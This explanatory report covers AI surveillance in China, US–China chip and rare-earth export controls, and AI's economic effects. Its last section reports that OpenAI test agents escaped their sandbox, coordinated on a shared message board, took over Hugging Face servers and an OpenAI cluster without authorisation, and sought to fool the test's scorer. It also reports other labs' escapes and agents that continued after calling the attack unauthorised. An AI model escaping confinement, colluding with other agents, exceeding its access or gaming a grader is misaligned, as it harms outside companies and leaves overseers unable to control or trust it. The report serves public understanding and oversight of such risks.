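This correlation could still mislead, because a fast-growing city, for example, might have both more protests and more money for new technology. The team therefore compared cities with different weather. When people are ready to protest in many cities on the same day, a thunderstorm may keep them at home in one city while they march in another. The storm doesn't depend on a city's growth or on police decisions, so if the second city then buys more AI, the protest is the likely reason.

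The method works only if the weather doesn't affect purchases in some other way, such as by damaging the local economy. The result held when the team controlled for local income and government revenue. The estimated effect of unrest caused by the weather was larger, at 0.35–0.38 standard deviations.

Measuring whether the AI then reduced unrest is harder, because areas with more unrest buy more of it. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look like a cause of protests. The study instead compared how areas with more and less AI responded to weather that usually makes unrest more likely. With one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. The effect was about half as large if the police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no clear difference.

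The study found no clear sign that AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had an effect similar to that of police AI. This suggests that better government or more enthusiasm for technology in the cities that buy police AI does not explain the result. Earlier unrest did not explain it either.

Even so, this finding is weaker than the one about purchases. Although the weather was close to random, the location of the AI was not, and police who bought it may also have become more repressive in ways that don't appear in contracts. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

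The contracts helped the companies as well. Within two years of its first police contract in an area with unrest, a company had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly 50%. About five of these were for commercial customers. Before the contracts, the companies had not been growing unusually fast. Companies with police contracts also gained more than those whose first contract, in an area with similar unrest, came from another part of the government.

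A likely reason is that working for the police gives a company huge amounts of data, which it can use to improve other products. Repression may therefore have helped innovation, which in turn gave the police better tools. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main reason for its success in AI.

### Exports and language models

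Companies with these police contracts also became about three times as likely to start exporting, but the team found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies. The team drew partly on a Carnegie Endowment bibliography of AI surveillance covering 75 countries. Companies outside China also exported. In 2018, for example, a German company supplied a security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macau.

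The sale of surveillance software doesn't show that the buyer gained much control. Facial recognition needs cameras, a database of faces and officers who act on a match. Even in China, which had all three, the AI worked much better where the police had also invested in cameras. A poorer government that buys only the software may get little from it.

Language models could extend surveillance from faces to what people write. Suppose a city's residents send a million messages a day and 100 of them are about organising a protest. An official who needs ten seconds per message can read about 2,900 in an eight-hour day, so reading all million would take nearly 350 officials. A model that is right 99% of the time would find 99 of the 100 protest messages and wrongly flag about 10,000 others. The state would then need only about four officials, to check the flagged messages.

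People may also volunteer their views to a chatbot. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes American campaign bots that talk to thousands of voters at once and record what each voter wants from politicians. A campaign can use these records to choose its next message, and a repressive government could use them to identify critics.

The surveillance ban at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that AI companies take the possibility of AI surveillance seriously even in a democracy, but it isn't evidence that any government has used AI this way.

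### Whether rulers would need fewer people

Surveillance may also change how rulers treat the police, officials and soldiers who carry out their orders. Every government depends on these people, and they can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but commandos would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. The risk of refusal gives rulers a reason to pay their forces well and to avoid orders that many would reject. If AI lets rulers govern with fewer people, they have less reason to do either.

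There is some evidence from China for the first half of this argument. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. But a government that hires fewer officers may still need their loyalty just as much, and the study did not measure whether officers lost pay, influence or the ability to refuse orders.

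A smaller force can even have more leverage over the ruler. Suppose a city has 1,000 officers and needs 900 of them to keep order, so the ruler can't keep order if 101 refuse. Now suppose AI cuts the number needed to 500. If the ruler keeps all 1,000 officers, 501 would have to refuse, but if the ruler saves money by cutting the force to 550, 51 would be enough. A small force is easier to vet and to pay well, though, so the ruler may not mind depending on it.

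The people who run the system gain leverage too. A technician who deletes a database may let thousands of protesters escape, whereas a patrol officer who looks away lets only a few go. The ruler could use AI to watch the technicians, but someone would have to run that system as well.

Police who use facial recognition to identify 10,000 protesters still need officers to find and detain them, and after a very large protest they may not have enough. The technology probably works better before a protest, when people stay at home because they expect the police to recognise them. The government then needs fewer officers because it faces fewer crowds, but if people lose that fear all at once, it will need the officers again.

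Rulers also depend on people outside the police. Most need taxes, which gives workers and businesses some power, at least as long as AI doesn't replace much of the workforce. Even without AI, governments with plenty of oil money depend less on taxpayers. A country with dangerous neighbours also needs an army, which can remove the ruler. Weak AI has not ended the need for soldiers, since even Ukraine's drones mostly have human pilots.

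AI also creates new dependencies. A government that relies on facial recognition needs chips, software updates and engineers, and the companies that provide them can use this as leverage, as the Pentagon found with Anthropic. Beraja and colleagues suggest that an autocrat who needs AI companies may have to promise to protect their property. But they also note that even China's most successful entrepreneurs are not secure from the state, so this leverage may be modest.

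Weak AI therefore seems more likely to change whom a ruler has to bargain with than to end the bargaining. Patrol officers and informers may lose influence to engineers, commanders and foreign suppliers. This could still make a government more repressive, because a ruler can satisfy a few hundred specialists more cheaply than a large police force drawn from the general population. The argument that AI could end the bargaining would be much stronger for a general system that could also do the specialists' work.

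## Chips, growth and economic power

Facial recognition, chatbots and AI agents all run on advanced chips, which very few companies can make. A country that controls the supply of these chips can hold a rival back by withholding them. A country can also gain economic power by using AI so widely that its workers produce more. The United States and China are pursuing both strategies. Withholding chips can hurt a rival within months, but it stops working if the rival finds another supplier. Higher productivity takes much longer to matter, but a foreign government can't easily take it away.

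### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC relies on machines from a few suppliers, above all ASML, a Dutch company whose lithography machines print circuits onto silicon with ultraviolet light. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough that the chip doesn't sit idle. This memory comes mostly from South Korea. Other firms build the chips into servers, which data centres run or rent out.

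A government can intervene at any of these steps. A ban on finished chips works at once, but a smuggler can ship a server containing them in a crate. Banning lithography machines takes longer to work, because factories keep the machines they already have. But the most advanced machines are very hard to smuggle, because they are the size of a bus and need their maker's engineers to keep them running. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reports that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all tightened limits on selling chipmaking technology to China.

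These limits appear to work. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that could fall to around 1% by 2028. David Feith, who favours strict controls, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. China would also suffer more than America from a general shortage, such as one caused by a war over Taiwan. Epoch estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to such shocks.

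### Four years of export controls

The United States first imposed broad limits on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, said they restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia then designed chips just below the limit, so the bureau tightened it in 2023 (Reuters, *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*). In December 2024, the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls (Covington, *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing*, 2024).

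US chip export policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licence requirement, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the requirement. It also banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, but soon lifted the ban. In December 2025 it allowed sales there of the H200, which is almost six times as powerful as the H20, for a 25% fee.

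Officials saw the H200 decision as a compromise, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). They thought selling China no chips would help Huawei, but Trump had refused to let China buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's latest generation. Critics feared that even the H200 would strengthen China's military.

Chinese officials were not keen on the sales either, and told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special cases, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions*. Even so, the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Far fewer may have arrived. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops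 shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. That would be about 80,000 chips if each cost $30,000.

Chinese companies also got computing power without licences. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a third of China's total, although the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes an indictment which alleges that an American officer visited a warehouse to check a company's servers and saw dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones.

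Renting chips abroad was simpler than smuggling them and, until November 2026, legal. A Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented foreign chips supplied 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips 22%. If so, nearly half of China's AI computing power came through gaps in the export controls.

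### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close the rental gap with a rule that requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world uses restricted chips to give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and a large AI data centre holds many thousands. The rule covers chips already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires licences for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

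If China's computing power doubles every year, and the rule removes the whole 24% with nothing to replace it, China would be set back about five months. That is a serious delay, and the Malaysian chips might go to American companies instead. But some data centre operators may find it more profitable to smuggle chips into China than to look for new customers.

The rule's effect will depend on enforcement and the courts. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, although the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, which companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance run while also building advanced models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau used to say its rules did not cover the service of providing computing power, and that the bureau had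 lobbied Congress for a law to change this.

At the start of December, data centres with Chinese customers had until February to get a licence or drop those customers. Nvidia had stopped even its licensed shipments to China and had not said whether the halt was permanent. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China".

### China's answer

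China also controls scarce inputs. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China began restricting exports of seven rare earths, metals used in electric motor magnets and military equipment. China mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths in 2024 and refined 91%, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

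In October 2025, China expanded its rare-earth export controls to cover foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). A $30,000 machine containing $30 worth of Chinese rare earths would have been covered. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

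Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the October controls for a year. For the same period, the United States suspended a rule that extended its own export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). China therefore gained a concession from its threat, but not access to Blackwell chips.

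In November 2026 China extended its suspension of new rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. It also extended the pause on its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to 27 January. Its general licensing rules and its ban on exports to the American military remain in place. Despite the truce, rare-earth exports to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs data reported by 24tv.ua.

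Each country can therefore hurt the other, but weakens its own position by doing so. Chip controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and American companies respond to mineral controls by having more reason to pay for refineries outside China. Refineries are probably easier to replace than ASML's machines, because several countries have deposits and the chemical expertise, but building enough of them would take years.

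### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability. Every leading model on that index from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models reached the same level an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026.

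Others disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and found the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that an independent index shows a steady gap and that the centre probably has a political agenda. AISI's estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents this drop as a general result, but AISI measured only cyber tasks. Together, these estimates suggest a gap of about half a year, with no clear trend.

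Epoch estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and 10% in China, yet this sevenfold advantage has given the United States a lead of only months. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth when it includes rented chips. The short lead doesn't show that the chip controls have failed, because nobody knows how large it would be without them. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls began, so there is hardly any earlier period to compare with. China might have drawn level if it had been free to buy every chip it wanted.

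Test scores also don't measure how many customers a laboratory can serve, which depends partly on its supply of chips. A laboratory can train one good model with a modest number of chips, but it needs far more to run that model for 100 million customers. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch. Scarce chips may explain part of that gap, although Chinese firms also charge less and give many models away.

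### Invention or diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a lead of a few months in AI matters much less than how widely a country uses it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compared earlier industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power. It had spread machine tools and standard parts across more of its industries, helped by schools that trained many engineers. Japan later led in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American firms made wider use of computers.

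*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites Ding's 2025 description of AI competition as a sprint to invent an advanced system followed by a marathon to put it to use. Jackson, of RAND, adds that countries also need to limit the damage from AI accidents and misuse. Suppose one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to such damage, while another starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses only 10. The second country catches up six years after the first started, when each has accumulated 360 units.

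Military experience supports Ding too. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues for their OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026) that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared an institution that can't adopt AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The paper also describes how factories first used electricity simply to replace a central steam engine, and gained much more when engineers redesigned them around many small motors.

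Chinese policy follows Ding's advice more closely than the American race for AGI does. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China concentrates on efficient models, adoption and AI in physical machines, partly because it is short of chips and capital. But the policy may not achieve wide adoption. In 2023 Ding argued that China was much worse at spreading new technology than at inventing it.

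The opposing argument is that a lead in AI grows over time, because the best AI helps to build the next one. Pruet and colleagues cite two well-known forecasts, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, in which even a small lead could become decisive.

Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once a model reaches a certain level, and the leading country gets there seven months before its rival. In those seven months, the leader does as much research as it would have done in 14 months at the old speed, so its lead in ability doubles. But when the rival reaches the same level, its research speeds up too, and it stays seven months behind. To extend its lead beyond seven months, the leader needs something the rival still lacks at that point, such as enough chips to run more experiments.

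The dispute therefore turns on how much AI progress depends on chips. A leader will struggle to extend its lead if most progress comes from ideas that others can copy, but if it comes from large experiments, the chip controls could matter far more in a few years than they do now. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers also say their models speed up their research, so the effect is not confined to one side. So far the lead has not clearly grown, which fits Ding's view better. His case would be much weaker for a system that could do nearly all AI research without people.

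### From faster tasks to more output

AI makes many tasks faster. Stanford's AI Index put the productivity gains at 14–50%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). But a company's output also depends on its other tasks.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Suppose a team spends 36 of every 100 hours writing code and the rest on planning, testing and review. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the same release takes about 77 hours, so the team can publish 30% more in the same time. Speeding up the coding further would help less and less, because even instant coding would leave 64 hours of other work.

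Downloads did not rise to match the extra releases, perhaps because the new software was less useful on average or because users had no time for more of it. The extra releases may therefore have added little to the economy, since software has to be used to have much economic effect.

Most American firms also don't use AI yet. The share that reported using it on the same Census Bureau question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach half. Adoption could speed up, but a firm may count as a user only because an employee drafts emails with a chatbot.

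Studies disagree about how AI has affected employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of people aged 22–25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement of workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI had almost no effect on earnings or hours in exposed occupations in Denmark.

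Both could be right, because the Danish study covered workers of all ages and an earlier period, and a firm can stop hiring juniors without cutting anyone's pay. But young programmers would probably have had a harder time finding work even without AI, because American technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before chatbots became popular. Fewer junior jobs are also poor evidence of national economic strength, because a firm may be producing more with fewer people or just producing less.

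### What an extra point of growth does

Suppose two economies are the same size and grow by 2% a year, until AI raises one country's growth to 3%. After ten years, that country's economy is larger by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1.03}{1.02}\right)^{10}\approx 1.10$$

Suppose AI raises a rich country's annual growth from 2% to 3%, which would be a very large gain. After a decade, its economy would be only about 10% larger than that of a rival that started at the same size and kept growing at 2%. It would take 71 years to become twice as large. The rival will usually adopt AI too, and if its growth rises to 2.7%, the lead after ten years is only 3%.

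A 10% lead would still be worth a lot, since a tenth of the American economy is about $3 trillion a year, roughly three times its defence budget. But households and companies would spend most of that on things other than defence, and a government would have years to respond to a rival's faster growth. Productivity could shift the balance of power quickly only if AI raised growth much more. An economy growing 7% a year would be 61% larger after a decade than one that started at the same size and grew 2% a year. The figures for adoption and software releases don't yet suggest growth anywhere near that fast.

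### Power inside a few companies

AI has shifted economic power between companies much faster than between countries. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies like these. A government that wants to use the best models therefore has few suppliers to choose from, as the Pentagon found.

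Revenue is also concentrated, but the latest figures are less reliable. OpenAI's finance chief said that its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $135 billion. It has grown very quickly, but it still equals less than half of 1% of the American economy.

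Open-weight models limit what these companies can charge. Customers who can wait a few months can download a model with the same ability, and The Decoder reports that the programming company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese one. Keeping the newest cyber models for selected partners creates an advantage that may also last only a few months. Computing power is harder to copy. A rival can match a model within a year but can't build a comparable set of data centres in that time, and it would probably have to buy the chips from Nvidia.

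That position has given Nvidia influence over American policy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for years that strict controls would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and Trump sided with him against parts of his own government. In November 2026 Huang lost his job and regained it 11 days later, in a scandal linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities were investigating over chips diverted to China. On 30 November Nvidia promised to apply the new rule worldwide and to require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that checks the chips' location, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). The government, which can forbid Nvidia to sell to China, will therefore rely partly on Nvidia's own software to detect chips that end up there.

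## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the response to it

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without being told to. The attack gave no country or company an advantage, so its effect on the balance of power depends on what people learned from it and what they did next. One incident can change what people believe about AI within a week, while a lead in chips or productivity takes years to matter.

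### How the agents got out

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to reach a hidden code, known as a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had weaker safeguards than the company's public products because OpenAI wanted to see what they could do. The agents that led the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

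OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they could all fetch software from the same internal server. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on that server, and other agents found it and replied. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board by 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% joined the board.

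On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents took control of some of the company's servers through previously unknown flaws, then moved on to others. About 700 agents took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board as the attack grew soon joined in.

The agents divided up the work, though they often got in one another's way. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the other agents.

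Hugging Face said the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently related to this test or a similar one, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company found no effect on other customers' models or data. But the agents had also collected passwords for databases, code and cloud services, so people who wanted to cause harm could have done far more damage with the same access.

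OpenAI was slow to notice the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI's monitoring raised no alarm until 19 July, by which time agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When heavy agent activity crashed the shared server in early July, the managers who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe an earlier version of the board, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

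Other laboratories besides OpenAI have had this problem. On 30 July Anthropic reported that its models had broken out of test environments and into outside systems three times, and Meta and Google have had similar breaches. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers escaped a test, faked results or acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

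### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions and concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a different conclusion. They could read more than a thousand full transcripts, which include the notes a model writes before it acts.

Most of the agents already had the flag, because they had worked out how the test generates it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, and they assumed in their notes that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring program worked, so that the agents could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the flag was obtained, so the attack could not have improved any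 agent's score.

The transcripts are better evidence of motive than the actions alone, although a model's notes are not a complete record of what causes its behaviour. In the notes that the investigators read, whenever agents discussed falsifying their own records, the stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not the people at OpenAI. This is mildly reassuring, but some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised and carried on anyway. Another agent paused after writing that it should not harm a real company's systems, and a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

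OpenAI limited what the outside investigators could examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they had six days on the company's premises and that OpenAI asked them to look at the events of 7–13 July. Their remit excluded the earlier escapes during training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though the investigators, who took no payment, said it had held back nothing else important to their conclusions.

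OpenAI is therefore the main source on why its training produced such agents. It found that complex cheating had become more common during one training run and had earned rewards, which may have taught the research model to cheat. It also blames impossible tasks. Before the attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

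If impossible tasks were the main cause, OpenAI could remove them or reward agents for giving up. That would help less if the problem is the agents' persistence, because ordinary customers also ask for things that can't be done. METR wants outside experts to run the models involved and examine their training data. That would be a good way to find out which explanation is right.

### Eight conditions for a warning shot

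A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a danger evident enough to prompt action. OpenAI itself called the attack one. One of the outside investigators, in a personal post, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. But an event can be alarming without leading anyone to do anything useful. AI safety writers who doubt that governments should wait for warning shots have proposed eight conditions for an effective one:

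1. It has to be likely enough to occur. This condition is for forecasting future events, and the attack passes because it happened.
2. It has to come early enough for people to prevent something worse. The attack probably passes, since nobody had yet built a general system. But the time available could run out while legislators argue.
3. It has to be visceral, meaning that people feel it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally", as Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, relates. But nobody died and no hospital or power station shut down, so the attack fails this condition with most of the public.
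4. It has to be sudden, because people get used to gradual change. The agents were inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and the public learned of the break-in and its cause within a week. This is a pass.
5. It has to surprise the people whose minds need to change. Researchers had warned for years that agents might do something like this, yet even one of the investigators was surprised. The attack probably passes for legislators who had thought of such abilities as a future problem.
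6. People have to attribute it to AI. This is the clearest pass, because OpenAI had the agents' messages and admitted that they were responsible.
7. It has to cause a backlash against further AI development, since alarm can also lead people to invest more in AI. Here the result is uncertain, because the attack has produced both reactions.
8. A suitable response has to be available, with people ready to promote it. Members of Congress had bills to offer, but the first would not have covered the attack, so this is a partial pass.

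An AI-assisted pandemic would meet almost exactly the conditions that this attack meets poorly. Everyone would feel its effects, but it might be impossible to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19. Even if they traced a new virus to one person, they would have to show that this person had depended on AI. Governments would also want AI to help design vaccines, so a backlash against AI might be weak. Even a high death toll would not guarantee that governments try to prevent another pandemic. COVID-19 killed at least 15 million people, and they have done surprisingly little since to stop the next one.

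The Minab school strike was also visceral and sudden. But officials blamed human error, which made it easy to see the strike as a failure by commanders. The bills that would release the Pentagon's report would not restrict AI targeting. The Hugging Face attack did far less harm than either of these, but it is much better evidence about AI.

### What followed by December 2026

A response that came after the attack did not necessarily come because of it. Some were already under way, and others had several causes.

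| Date in 2026 | Response | Under way before the attack? | Do those responsible cite the attack? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Yes | No | Yes, with start dates from 2026 to 2028 |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | Unclear | Yes | No, still a bill |
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | No | Yes, along with a new model's abilities | No |
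| 9–10 September | Two senators demand information from OpenAI | No | Yes | No |
| 25 September | United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents | Partly | Not clearly | No |
| 28 September | Report that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Not clearly, the reported reason is its own tests | No |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Partly | Not clearly | No |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | No | Yes | Only if a court orders changes |
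| November–December | Three bills to regulate the most capable models | One of them | In part | Not yet |

The companies acted first. OpenAI isolated the research model and delayed its largest training runs. *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in training models for release, which OpenAI announced on 18 August. OpenAI tightened its safeguards partly because of the attack and partly because of what the first Astra model could do, so it might have taken some of these steps without the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

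These measures did not prevent another escape at OpenAI. On 20 September an agent in a training run got out of its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but did not stop the run for another two hours.

OpenAI then paused most work in which its most capable models could use tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. By pausing, OpenAI risked falling behind competitors that could keep working, but it also chose the timing itself.

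Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into the attack, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models (AP, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hawley complained that OpenAI had removed important details from its account. He set a deadline of 1 October for answers to 16 questions (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*). Altman declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing on 30 September. Hawley described his approach to liability as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

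In its lawsuit, California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested these claims, and they don't mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court order to change how it tests models could matter much more.

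### Why the binding rules came first

California, New York and Illinois had written their rules before the attack, although several of the duties begin after it. In *United States*, Tam describes a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois law, which the governor signed before the attack, will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

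The Trump administration was already worried about AI and cybersecurity when the agents reached Hugging Face. In June, it had issued an order asking developers for voluntary commitments, including government review of models before release. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* reports that the administration had also used export controls to slow down Anthropic's Mythos and Fable over security concerns.

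The White House accord was also voluntary and has no penalties of its own. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that such commitments can still shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A plaintiff might therefore use a company's broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told laboratories to report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) opens with a strict-sounding quotation: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

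By early December, the companies had agreed to deadlines for their promises. They would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Some of those controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind is close to what happened in July.

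The agreement with China is harder to connect to the attack. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported the agreement after a summit between Trump and Xi, and the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. A way to report incidents could still be useful if an agent from one country broke into systems in the other, because the victim might otherwise suspect a deliberate attack.

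U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. The sponsors cited the July attack as a reason for the bill, but it would probably not have applied, because the attack began in a structured test with a model that OpenAI had not released.

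Later proposals fit the problem better. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June, before the attack. It has no binding federal safety standards.
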